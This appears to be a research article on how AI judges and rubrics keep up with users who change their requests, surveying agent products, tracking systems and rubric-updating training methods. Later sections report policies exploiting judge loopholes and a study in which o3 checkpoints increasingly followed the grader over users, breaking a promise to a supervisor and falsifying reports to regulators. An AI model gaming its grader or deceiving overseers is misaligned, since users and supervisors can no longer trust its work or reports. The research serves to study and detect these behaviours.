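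The Codex agent reads the message itself, and OpenAI tells users they can adjust constraints this way while a goal is running. Yet its guide to Goals describes the completion standard as "fixed", and OpenAI's *Follow a goal* advises users whose progress reports become vague to tighten the goal rather than keep adding one-off instructions. This advice matters because the agent can't rewrite the stored goal. In the code, its tools only let it create a goal when none exists, read the current one, or mark it complete or blocked. At the start of each automatic turn, Codex resends the stored text as a hidden user message with an instruction to preserve the original scope, so the agent reads the old request after the correction. A capable model may well work out what the user wants, but the prompt makes this harder than it needs to be.

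RubricMiddleware has a similar problem. The old rubric stays in force if the application passes only the new message, and the grader's feedback enters the conversation as a human message, according to LangChain. The agent could then see "drop the pricing section" followed by "the pricing section is missing", apparently from the same person. LangChain tags these messages as synthetic, but the agent may not see the tag. In Outcomes, by contrast, the feedback begins by identifying its source as an independent grader, so the agent can at least distinguish it from the user's messages.

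### Work that has already passed

The four products also differ in whether criteria still apply after the judge accepts the work. Claude Code clears a goal once its condition holds and doesn't restore it when the user reopens the session. A user who later changes the request gets no automatic check until they set a new goal.

RubricMiddleware can do the opposite and apply a stale rubric after the user switches goals. If the application keeps the conversation and the user asks for an email to the board after the report has passed, the documented behaviour implies that the grader will run again with the report's rubric, which the user might not know exists.

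Outcomes keeps a history of finished outcomes, but each new grader checks the entire work from scratch. A criterion that passed under the old rubric therefore gets a new verdict under the new one. This requires more grading than checking only what changed, but it avoids mixing verdicts from two versions of the criteria.

None of the makers documents a step that removes accepted work the user no longer wants. The message Codex sends after an edit discourages the agent from continuing old work but doesn't include an instruction to undo existing work. As with the judge's checklist, deleting the pricing requirement isn't enough in any of these products, and the user has to ask for a report without the pricing section.

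### Whether the judge should read the conversation

Nowicki and Bhat argue that the judge should not see the agent's reasoning. An agent that grades itself will report success whenever it believes it has succeeded, and is unlikely to recheck a quotation it thinks it remembers. A separate grader with a fresh context can't pick up those beliefs. This argument counts against the Codex design in particular, although Codex's audit prompt is meant to address the same weakness by requiring evidence.

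Claude Code's small model is separate from the agent but reads what the agent has written. If Claude states that the report fits on two pages but never shows the page count, the small model has to accept the claim or require proof. Anthropic advises naming the check in the condition, such as a command and its expected result, which reduces the risk of accepting an unsupported claim. The makers of these products publish no figures on how often an agent's explanations sway the judge.

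The best choice depends partly on whether anyone will talk to the agent during the run. If a developer starts an overnight job and nobody sends a message until morning, a judge that reads only the work and the rubric misses no new requests. If a user is steering the agent every few minutes, the same judge will be wrong after each change until someone updates the rubric, though its mistakes are predictable. A judge that reads the conversation might apply the new condition on one turn and the old one on the next, which is harder to diagnose.

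A grader can have access to the conversation, the files, or both. LangChain's *introducing rubrics for deepagents* promotes the company's grader for being able to access both. Such a grader can find the user's latest request and then open the report to check whether the agent followed that request, but it also reads the agent's account of its own work.

A developer could avoid most of that exposure by giving the judge the user's messages without the agent's. None of the four products documents this option. The judge would learn about the pricing section without reading the agent's case for its own draft. The program would sometimes have to include the agent's question as well, because a reply like "yes, the second one" means nothing without it.

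Users can already get part of the benefit by writing the kind of criterion described earlier, which refers to whatever sections they most recently asked for. This should work in Claude Code, because the small model can look up the request, but an Outcomes grader would have no request to look up. An application could fix this by copying each user message word for word into a file and adding an instruction to the rubric for the grader to read it. If the agent wrote that file instead, it would be writing part of the standard for its own work.

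## Working out the current criteria from the conversation

Users tell the agent what has changed, so a program could update the judge's criteria from the conversation without someone editing them. GitHarness, the system for long tasks, shows in detail how this could work. Yang and colleagues built it to help an agent resume work after a change. It doesn't write rubrics, but it produces a complete statement of what the user currently wants, which a second program could split into criteria.

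### From a message to an updated requirement

Yang and colleagues divide changes into three types. In a *completion*, the user supplies a missing detail, or asks for a different format or a fuller explanation. In an *elicitation*, the user adds something new, such as another company to compare, often after seeing a result. Elicitation resembles criteria drift because looking at the work gives the user the idea. In a *shift*, the user replaces, corrects or withdraws a requirement. The researchers used these types to build test conversations. GitHarness doesn't need to identify the type of a change, as long as it gets the resulting requirement right.

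To detect changes, GitHarness sends every user message to a model called the Git Agent, along with the current requirement and an index of earlier ones. Some messages change nothing, such as a request for a progress report. Others cancel a requirement that the user stated much earlier. In one *TurnFlow* (2026) test case, an anniversary dinner initially has to meet several guests' restrictions, two of which later stop applying.

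New information can also come from a tool. In an example from *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), a customer claims gold status and a lookup shows silver. The lookup corrects a fact but doesn't change what the customer wants, so a tracker should track facts and wishes separately. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) stores them in separate layers and reports better task completion on three benchmarks with eight models.

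The Git Agent then decides which requirements the message affects. Its prompt treats each name, number, filter and relationship as a slot. If the user corrects a value, the agent must replace it everywhere it occurs and leave the other slots alone. It must write the result as a full requirement that makes sense without the conversation, never as "change X and keep everything else". A judge also needs complete requirements, because it can't check a draft against "everything else".

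Withdrawals require more care, and GitHarness handles them with a saved history. After each successful turn, it stores the requirement together with a copy of the work. Suppose the user asks for the company report, then for a pricing section, then for figures in euros, and finally withdraws the pricing section:

| Version | Requirement | Work starts from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revenue, three rivals, two pages | Nothing |
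| 2 | The same, plus a pricing section | Version 1 |
| 3 | The same as version 2, in euros | Version 2 |
| 4 | Revenue, three rivals, two pages, in euros | Version 1 |

For the last message, the Git Agent looks for the version just before the pricing section appeared, then reapplies the later changes that still apply. Version 4 therefore branches from version 1 and still uses euros. If the pricing section had been in the opening request, every earlier version would include it, and the agent would have to cut it from the latest draft.

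In symbols, the Git Agent $\pi$ reads the new message $q_t$ and the graph of earlier versions $V_{t-1}$. It returns the full requirement $Q_t$, the version to start from $b_t$, and a hint $h_t$ about what to change. A second agent $F$ then turns the work saved with that version, $W_{b_t}$, into the new work $W_t$:

$$\pi(q_t, V_{t-1}) = (Q_t, b_t, h_t)$$

$$W_t = F(Q_t, h_t, W_{b_t})$$

If an earlier version already meets the requirement, GitHarness returns that version's saved work unchanged. Otherwise, it either patches a copy of the chosen version or starts from scratch. Its prompt recommends starting from scratch when the work takes little effort to redo.

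A judge could likewise reuse the scores saved with an earlier version when the user goes back to it. But GitHarness adds a version only if the agent finishes normally, which would be wrong for a judge because the user's new requirement holds even if the agent crashes while acting on it.

Asking a small model to keep such a record can backfire. In *StateWise*, Llama 3.1 8B met 79% of the active constraints in ordinary chat, but only 59% when prompted to write out the current constraints before each answer. Its lists were exactly right 0.3% of the time. It left out rules, invented others from the content of the task, and never listed anything as withdrawn. Training raised the share of correct lists to 92% for familiar kinds of constraint, but the trained model followed withdrawn rules more often than the untrained one (26% against 11%). Writing down the right requirements and acting on them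 are evidently separate skills, at least in small models, so a judge could also list the right criteria and fail to apply them.

The wording of the record also matters. When the researchers gave the untrained model a correct list of active rules, it followed 15% of the withdrawn ones. When they added the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, it followed 38%. This is a problem because a judge sometimes needs a criterion that mentions what the user withdrew, such as "has no pricing section". The risk is probably smaller for a judge that checks one criterion at a time than for a model that writes the report, so a developer could put the prohibition in the judge's rubric and leave it out of the agent's summary.

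### How much GitHarness improves the work

Yang and colleagues turned 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks into seven-turn conversations. Each ends at the original request, as in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, so the original grader still works. They compared GitHarness with an agent that simply continues, one that restarts each turn from a restated request, and one that summarizes the conversation and its tool calls (a method called U-Fold). These are the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in one of three agent frameworks:

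| Method | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair | Research reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 75 | 71 | 37 | 67 | 47.6 |
| Restart | 76 | 72 | 45 | 68 | 46.8 |
| Summarize | 80 | 81 | 32 | 73 | 38.2 |
| GitHarness | 94 | 78 | 58 | 74 | 50.0 |

GitHarness made large gains on maths and search, but it beat summarizing by only one task on software repair and lost to it by three on database queries. On software repair, it used 1.3 million tokens per task, compared with 4.9 million for continuing and 3.6 million for restarting. Across two models, three frameworks and five kinds of task, it beat continuing in all 30 combinations and matched or beat the best alternative in 28.

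Much of the benefit seems to come from stating the requirement correctly. A school maths problem involves little work worth saving, and GitHarness still scored 92 on maths when it couldn't patch old work. Choosing the right version to start from matters more for software. When GitHarness always had to start from the latest version, its software score fell from 74 to 44, well below the 67 for an agent with no tracking, so a tracker that can't return to earlier versions may be worse than none.

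GitHarness kept its advantage in longer sessions. In 30-turn conversations that mixed two to four tasks, it scored 84 on maths, compared with 78 for summarizing, 62 for continuing and 59 for restarting. However, all these conversations were scripted, and the researchers list ambiguous or conflicting feedback as an unsolved problem. The Git Agent can look up an old version, commit to a new requirement or reuse an old result, but it can't ask the user what a message meant.

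### A tracking judge with the answer key

Yang and colleagues also trained a smaller Git Agent, Qwen3-8B, partly on scores from an LLM judge. At each turn, the judge checks three things:

- *Requirement fidelity*: the written requirement omits nothing and invents nothing.
- *Base optimality*: the chosen version allows the most reuse of compatible work.
- *Staleness exclusion*: withdrawn requirements are gone.

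The reward for turn $t$ is

$$R_t^{\text{track}} = J(\hat{Q}_t, \hat{b}_t, q_t, I_t)$$

where $\hat{Q}_t$ and $\hat{b}_t$ are the agent's requirement and chosen version, and $q_t$ is the user's message. The last input, $I_t$, is the annotated true requirement state, which the researchers know because they constructed the conversation. The judge only has to compare the agent's version with the right answer. In ordinary use nobody has that answer, so the judge would have to work out what the user wants from the same ambiguous messages as the agent. The training results don't show whether it could.

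Tracking the user's current requirements is hard. When training rewarded only the finished task, the agent's final statement of the requirement matched the reference on 47% of 200 validation tasks in maths and database queries, and its task score was 70. When training rewarded only tracking, the match rate rose to 53% but the task score was 65. An agent can evidently produce the right result from an imperfect statement of the request. A judge has less room for error, since every missing or invented criterion directly affects the score.

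Even without an answer key, a program can check that every criterion cites a user message, that no requirement has two values, and that no requirement listed as withdrawn remains among the criteria. These checks would catch a forgotten deletion but not a misread message, because the wrong criterion would still cite something the user wrote.

### Judges that remember the user

Some requirements never appear in the conversation because the user takes them for granted. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo et al., 2026) gives an LLM judge a profile of the user and a memory built from that user's ratings on other kinds of tasks. The memory records how generously the user rates, which formats they prefer, and what separates their 3s from their 4s and their 4s from their 5s. The judge first decides whether a reply meets this user's standard for a 4, which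 counts as satisfied, and then whether it deserves a 5.

The judge was tested on 6,474 replies that 90 people had rated while planning recipes, gifts, trips or courses of study. In the table, F1 combines the share of dissatisfied turns that a method finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

| Method | Correlation with the user's ratings | F1 for dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|
| Best generic judge on each measure | 0.21 | 0.30 |
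| The user's ratings of similar earlier turns | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Judge with memory | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Looking up old ratings without any judging gave nearly the same correlation. This means much of the gain in correlation comes from knowing how a person tends to rate. The memory is more useful for spotting dissatisfaction. In a test on 20 users, it raised F1 from 0.05 to 0.35, and adjusting the scores to each user's past ratings raised F1 to 0.41. That adjustment ranks all the turns in a set of conversations, including later ones, so a judge couldn't apply it as described during a task.

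The memory also stays fixed during the task, so the judge can learn of a change only from the current conversation. If the memory shows that a user likes detailed answers and the user now asks for one page, the judge has two conflicting standards. A developer should instruct the judge to give the latest request priority.

### Inferring the request from the response

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to score responses, without written criteria. A model reads only the response and guesses the instruction that produced it. A program then scores the response by how closely the guess matches the real instruction. For example, if the question is which animal symbolizes the United States and the response is "pandas", the model may guess that the question was about China, and the mismatch lowers the score.

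Wang and colleagues tested the method, FLIP, by having 13 models of up to 8 billion parameters pick the best of four responses, where guessing gives 25%. FLIP averaged 34.5%, compared with 21.0% for the best method of direct judging with the same models. It did best at detecting off-topic responses (59.6%, compared with 27.3% for direct judging) and scored below chance on precise instructions (23.3%). Strong models gain little from it. On the off-topic set, GPT-4.1 scored 75.0% with FLIP and 73.4% as an ordinary judge.

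If the request has changed, the program still needs to know which instruction counts as the real one. FLIP compares the two instructions by word overlap: twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in both. Suppose the model reads a draft without a pricing section and guesses "write a report on revenue and three rivals". For a draft with the section, it guesses "write a report on revenue pricing and three rivals". The scores then depend on how the program words the requirement:

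| Requirement used for comparison | Draft without pricing | Draft with pricing |
|---|---|---|
| write a report on revenue pricing and three rivals (old) | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| write a report on revenue and three rivals | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| write a report on revenue and three rivals without pricing | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The old requirement favours the wrong draft, as a stale checklist does. The last requirement, a prohibition, also favours it, because the word "pricing" in the prohibition matches the draft that breaks it. If the program scores by word overlap, it should leave out a withdrawn requirement, whereas a checklist often needs the explicit prohibition.

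For longer conversations, FLIP gives the model the history as context. If the previous draft had a pricing section and the new one doesn't, the model might well guess that the user asked to drop it. That could make FLIP a useful check on whether the agent followed the latest message, though it wouldn't cover the user's earlier requirements.

### When each criterion applies

A criterion can state a real requirement and still be impossible to score because it concerns the wrong part of the conversation. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a benchmark where users add constraints over as many as ten turns. The benchmark scores only the final response, but some rubric items asked about the first response, the fifth turn or the whole conversation. The researchers removed 462 such items from 193 tasks and dropped 17 tasks that had no other items. The earlier responses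 were also fixed text from another model, so a judge applying those items would have graded the wrong model's work.

A program can avoid this by storing two more facts with each criterion: the turns during which it is in force, and the outputs it covers. Let criterion $k$ start at turn $s_k$ and end at turn $e_k$, with $e_k = \infty$ if the user never withdraws it. The criteria in force at turn $t$ are

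$$A_t = \{k : s_k \le t < e_k\}$$

In the four-version example, the pricing criterion starts at turn 2 and ends at turn 4. A judge choosing a draft to deliver now should score every draft with $A_4$. A developer who wants to know whether the agent followed instructions at turn 3 should use $A_3$, under which the pricing section was correct. The program needs the start and end turns to select the right criteria for each case.

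User requests differ in how long they apply. "Show me an outline first" covers one reply, "the report is in euros" covers the current draft, and "always answer in French" covers every reply from then on. The Git Agent's prompt similarly distinguishes temporary constraints from lasting changes. If a program stores a one-off request as permanent, that criterion will be out of date one turn later.

Criteria that apply to every reply are also harder to score reliably. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, even the two judges that agreed most often disagreed on about one item in 18. If disagreements were independent, those judges would agree on every reply in a ten-reply conversation only 56% of the time.

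Every constraint in the benchmark stays in force once the user states it, and the models followed early constraints as often as recent ones in conversations of four to ten turns. A tracker should therefore drop a criterion because of something the user said or did, never because of its age alone.

### Missing a change and inventing one

A tracker can miss a real change, which leaves an outdated criterion in place. It can also report a change that didn't happen and lead the agent to delete something the user still wants. Making the tracker more cautious about reporting changes reduces false reports but causes it to miss more real changes.

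Suppose the user writes "the pricing section feels like a bit much". Let $p$ be the probability that they want it removed, $L_m$ the cost of missing that change and $L_i$ the cost of inventing it. Keeping the criterion has an expected cost of $pL_m$, and dropping it costs $(1-p)L_i$. If the user would answer correctly, a question that costs $c$ is worth asking when

$$c < \min\big(pL_m,\; (1-p)L_i\big)$$

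Say $p$, the probability that the user has dropped the criterion, is 0.6, and that missing a change wastes 5 minutes of the user's time while inventing one wastes 10. The expected loss is 3 minutes if the agent keeps the criterion and 4 if it drops it, so a question that takes one minute is worthwhile. If the user had written "delete the pricing section", $p$ might be 0.98, and the agent should drop the criterion without asking because the expected loss would be only 0.2 minutes.

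If saved versions let the user restore the section in one minute, the expected time lost by dropping it falls from 4 minutes to 0.4, so asking the question is no longer worth the minute it takes, even for the vague message. The agent still has to tell the user what it removed, or they may not notice in time.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that automates this kind of decision. REVOIR keeps several weighted guesses about what the user wants. It simulates the user's answer to a question, estimates how much that answer would improve its next action, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated household tasks with hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model trained to ask questions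 satisfied 44% and posed roughly five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR was the only method that needed less clarification overall when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards.

Ordinary models don't seem to judge well when to ask for clarification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. According to the literature review in *AgentAbstain* (2026), ten models asked too few questions on an earlier benchmark, and the problem grew worse as conversations got longer. Users also have more chances to change their minds in longer conversations.

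### When a question is worth the interruption

The value of an answer depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from task descriptions and supplied it at fixed points during the work. The table shows the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on a tool-use benchmark, separated by whether the missing information concerned the goal or an input, such as which data source to use.

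| When the information arrived | Goal | Input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal early gave almost the full benefit, while learning it after 70% of the work gave none. Each group had only 5 to 28 combinations of task and model. The abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none is too strong, because in software repair, learning a constraint after 90% of the work still raised success from 0.56 to 0.68.

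When Gulati and colleagues let models decide whether to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50%, which is too late for most questions about the goal. These models are no longer current, and the missing information was something the user had wanted from the start, so the timing may differ when a user changes their mind. A judge has to ask before anything acts on its score, so a judge that decides whether an agent continues has to ask before its next verdict.

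Limiting the number of questions can reduce the burden on users while preserving most of the task reward. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in customer service, with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. They measured the burden on the user by counting one unit for each question, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable. Limits of one to three questions reduced this burden by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task reward. When human annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, their judgments of which took more effort matched the measure 75% of the time.

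By this measure, "Do you want the pricing section removed or just shortened?" should count for little more than one unit, because it is short and only the user can answer it. "Please confirm your current requirements" would count for more, because it makes the user repeat what is already in the conversation.

Zhang and colleagues also had the agent block any proposed question whose answer was already in a memory of the user's exact words. This reduced the burden by another 13% with little loss of reward. If users change their minds, however, the memory may hold an outdated answer, and the agent would block a question it needs to ask. A program that records when each requirement starts and ends could prevent this by letting the agent ask again whenever a later message casts doubt on the old answer.

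## Training against criteria that change or fall behind

During training, the policy and the user's request both change, and criteria that worked on the policy's early answers can stop working on its later ones. Researchers now have several methods for rewriting rubrics as training goes on. Most of them guard against the kind of change a user makes, so they are not a ready-made answer to users who change their minds.

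### How a rubric score becomes a training signal

The main methods in this area use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight, and a judge scores each one against the rubric. A program then compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\hat{A}_i$ is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

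Suppose the user has dropped the pricing section from the company report but the checklist still requires it. The policy writes four drafts. Three leave the section out and score 0.74, and one includes it and scores 1.00. The mean is 0.805 and the standard deviation is about 0.11, so the three drafts that follow the user's change each get an advantage of −0.58, and the one that doesn't gets +1.73.

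Giving the pricing criterion a lower weight wouldn't help here, because the drafts tie on everything else and dividing by the standard deviation rescales any remaining difference to the same size. A stale criterion with a weight of 0.01 would produce almost the same advantages. The weight matters only while other criteria also separate the drafts, so a stale criterion gains influence as the policy learns to satisfy the rest of the rubric. It has no influence if every draft follows the user's instructions, because they all lose the same points.

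### Why researchers rewrite rubrics during training

The same arithmetic gives one reason to change a rubric partway through training. Once every answer meets a criterion, the criterion adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out, so the policy learns little from it. Researchers call such a criterion saturated. Ding and colleagues point out in *EvoRubrics* that a strict rubric can cause the same problem early in training by giving every answer a low score.

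The other reason is that policies learn to exploit loopholes. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical conversations with a small model as the judge. The training reward rose while the scores from three stronger judges on separate test prompts fell. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only says that guidelines differ by region, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

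To test how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that earned it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 70%. When the deletion removed only generic statements, the rates were 93% and 95%, so the judges did detect the missing content, but not often. A clearer criterion may help, but the judge is also part of the problem.

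### Adding criteria from a memory

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to answer prompts and to write criteria. In each round, the model writes eight answers, reads them alongside the existing rubric, and proposes four sets of new criteria. A frozen copy of the original model rejects criteria that contain errors, repeat others or demand things the prompt doesn't support. Another frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B, grades the eight answers on the criteria that remain.

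The model earns a reward for its criteria if they pass the check, if they separate the answers, and if a set's scores agree with those from the other sets. The set with the most agreement goes into a memory for that prompt, which holds at most ten criteria. A criterion leaves the memory once every answer meets it, and the oldest ones make way when the memory is full. The base rubric, which exists before training starts, never changes. An answer $o$ earns

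$$R(o) = S_{\text{base}}(o) + S_{\text{pool}}(o) - p_{\text{len}}(o)$$

where $S_{\text{base}}$ is its score on the base rubric, $S_{\text{pool}}$ its score on the remembered and newly written criteria, and $p_{\text{len}}$ a penalty for excessive length.

The table gives average scores on five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science:

| Rubric used in training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
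| No training | 48.3 | 54.5 |
| Fixed rubric | 52.9 | 59.1 |
| Fixed rubric plus criteria from a separate, untrained model | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| EvoRubric | 56.3 | 61.1 |

New criteria had almost no effect when an untrained model of the same size wrote them, so the benefit depends on their quality. The validity check matters for the same reason. Without it, 39% of the criteria in a sample of final memories were invalid, compared with 5% when it was used, and the trained model did worse than the untrained one on one medical benchmark. Human annotators compared answers to 50 medical prompts without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred EvoRubric's answers in 42% of cases and those of the version with an untrained criteria writer in 28%. They found EvoRubric's answers more concise and relevant, but tended to find the other version's more complete.

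### Replacing criteria that every answer meets

A memory that grows and shrinks can lose a criterion that still works. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by replacing only saturated criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts, with eight scripts per request. If all eight get full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 may replace it with one that captures a remaining difference between them. It can replace up to three criteria at a time.

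In one case, all eight scripts included every element the user had asked for, so GPT-5.4 replaced the criterion that checked for those elements with one that checked whether the events make causal sense. A script whose ending explained its earlier clues kept full marks. Another got zero because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

Each replacement keeps the old criterion's identifier and maximum score, so the rubric's number of criteria and maximum total stay the same. The judge rescores the same eight scripts before the policy update, so no comparison mixes old and new criteria. The new version is then saved for the next time the prompt appears in training.

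Tian and colleagues got the best results when replacements described a flaw to avoid. The policy then averaged 75.8 out of 100 across three types of video, compared with 72.0 with fixed rubrics for each request. Their adaptations of two earlier rewriting methods scored 71.6 and 70.4, slightly below the matching fixed rubrics, so changing a rubric doesn't automatically improve results. GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacements and scored the test, which could favour RARE, but human raters preferred RARE's scripts in 38 of 60 pairs and the fixed-rubric scripts in 13.

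The replacement criteria also saturate. On the second pass through the data, 846 of those that had exposed room for improvement came up again unchanged, and about a quarter of these had already saturated.

### Rewording criteria without changing the target

Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, alternates between training the policy and adjusting the rubric. The judge gives three scores per criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. MetaRubric uses the lowest of the three scores to limit undeserved credit.

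After each stage of training, a program gives more weight to kinds of criteria that the policy often fails. It groups criteria by importance and by how they respond to a change in the facts. Each group $g$ has an adjustment $\tau_g$ that starts at zero and follows the rule

$$\tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \overline{L}), \qquad w_k = \omega_h\, e^{\tau_g}$$

where $L_g$ is the group's failure rate, $\overline{L}$ the average across groups, $\eta$ the step size, and $\omega_h$ the base weight for criteria of that importance. With their step size of 0.1, a group that fails 30 percentage points more often than average gains about 3% in weight. A cap keeps the total gain to 20%, so that a minor criterion can't overtake a major one.

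A model can also propose clearer wording for a criterion. The program accepts the new wording only if it brings verdicts on held-out answers closer to a reference panel's and a second model approves its meaning. The second model compares the edit with the original rubric, and its prompt instructs it to reject wording that weakens an unmet requirement or "introduces a new target".

Qwen3-4B reached 78.4% accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, when trained with MetaRubric, compared with 72.4% with ordinary GRPO and 76.6% with the strongest alternative training algorithm. Each result comes from a single training run. Freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered scores by 3.2 points on HealthBench-Hard and 4.4 on a dental benchmark, which is better evidence that the rubric changes themselves help.

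A new model trained on the finished rubric scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. Fan and Yoon suggest that criteria suited to late training may not suit the beginning. If they are right, a rubric from the end of one model's training is a poor choice for training a new model.

Other methods also tie the rubric to something fixed. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's best answer with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote before training, and repairs any criterion the policy has exploited. EvoRubrics (Ding and colleagues), which is separate from EvoRubric, rewards its rubric writer partly for staying close to preset rubrics. Two methods improve the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for bad answers that pass the rubric, and *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan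 and colleagues, 2026) adds a criterion only if meeting it improves sample answers.

### Criteria that follow the policy and criteria that follow the user

In all this work, the request behind a prompt stays the same throughout training. The rubric changes because the policy has improved at the task or learned to exploit the rubric. The fixed parts keep the rubric from drifting toward whatever the policy already does, but they would also keep it from adapting when a user's objective changes.

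Suppose the original rubric includes the pricing section and the user then withdraws it. None of the papers tests this, but their rules imply the following:

| Method | What prompts a change | What happens to the pricing criterion |
|---|---|---|
| EvoRubric | Answers differ in ways the rubric misses | It stays permanently, as part of the base rubric |
| RARE | Every answer gets full marks on a criterion | It stays until every draft has a pricing section |
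| MetaRubric | Unclear wording, or frequent failures | It stays, perhaps with slightly more weight |

RARE's rule for replacing criteria is sensible for a fixed task but wrong for a requirement the user has withdrawn. For example, if the user no longer wants a pricing section and every draft omits it, RARE keeps the pricing criterion because all-zero scores may indicate an unmet requirement. If one draft includes the section, RARE keeps the criterion because it separates the drafts. RARE can replace the criterion only once every draft includes the section, and by then the policy has learned to ignore the user.

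A method for user-driven change would need to be triggered by a message rather than by scores, because scores can't distinguish a requirement that the policy keeps failing from one that the user has dropped. The anchor would have to be the latest requirement state, and the program would have to be free to delete or reverse a criterion. It would also have to check any criteria derived from the old request, since a remembered criterion such as "compares list prices with discounted prices" makes no sense once the pricing section is gone. RARE's identifiers wouldn't help to find such a criterion, because a replacement keeps the old criterion's place and points but can concern something else.

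The change would also need to appear in the policy's input. RARE doesn't show the policy its rubric, which is fair when the new criteria only require a better version of the same script. But a policy can't learn to follow retractions if it loses points for including a pricing section that nobody told it to drop. The training prompts would have to be conversations in which the request changes, like those that Tack and colleagues used, and the judge would have to score the whole group of drafts under the criteria in force at that turn.

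MetaRubric's paired prompts could be adapted for objectives that change mid-task. Fan and Yoon pair each prompt with a copy in which one fact differs, such as a patient's age, and label each criterion as unchanged, changed, dropped or added in the copy. A developer could similarly pair a conversation in which the user withdraws the pricing section with one in which they don't. The policy would lose credit for including the section in the first conversation and earn credit for it in the second, so it couldn't do well on both by always including it.

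The program could make both kinds of update together, as long as it applies the user's change first. Otherwise it might refine a criterion that the user's change is about to remove. It would also need a reliable record of what the user wants, which GitHarness's tracking reward trains for.

### What a policy learns when its grader and its users disagree

A policy rewarded for restoring an unwanted pricing section might learn to put pricing sections in reports, or to ignore users who withdraw requests. It might also learn the more general habit of working out what the grader checks and supplying that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this general habit *reward-seeking* and defines it as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

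Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and one that follows the user act alike whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study on OpenAI's alignment blog, includes a case where the two would act differently. A user asks for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt shows a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4. Examples like this can't show conclusively whether a model follows the grader or the user, because it may suspect that the prompt is a test and act accordingly.

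Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which describe a grader that rewards one coding style and another party that prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party, the measure is

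$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If one copy of the model uses the style in 70% of its programs when the grader rewards it, and the other copy uses it in 40% when the second party prefers it, the gap is 30 points. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference more than the second party's. The second party is needed because a model that learns only about the grader may treat the grader's preference as the users' preference too.

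They applied this to four checkpoints from a single training run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints against all three. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority. The growth was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two.

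A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
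|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the other checkpoint when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

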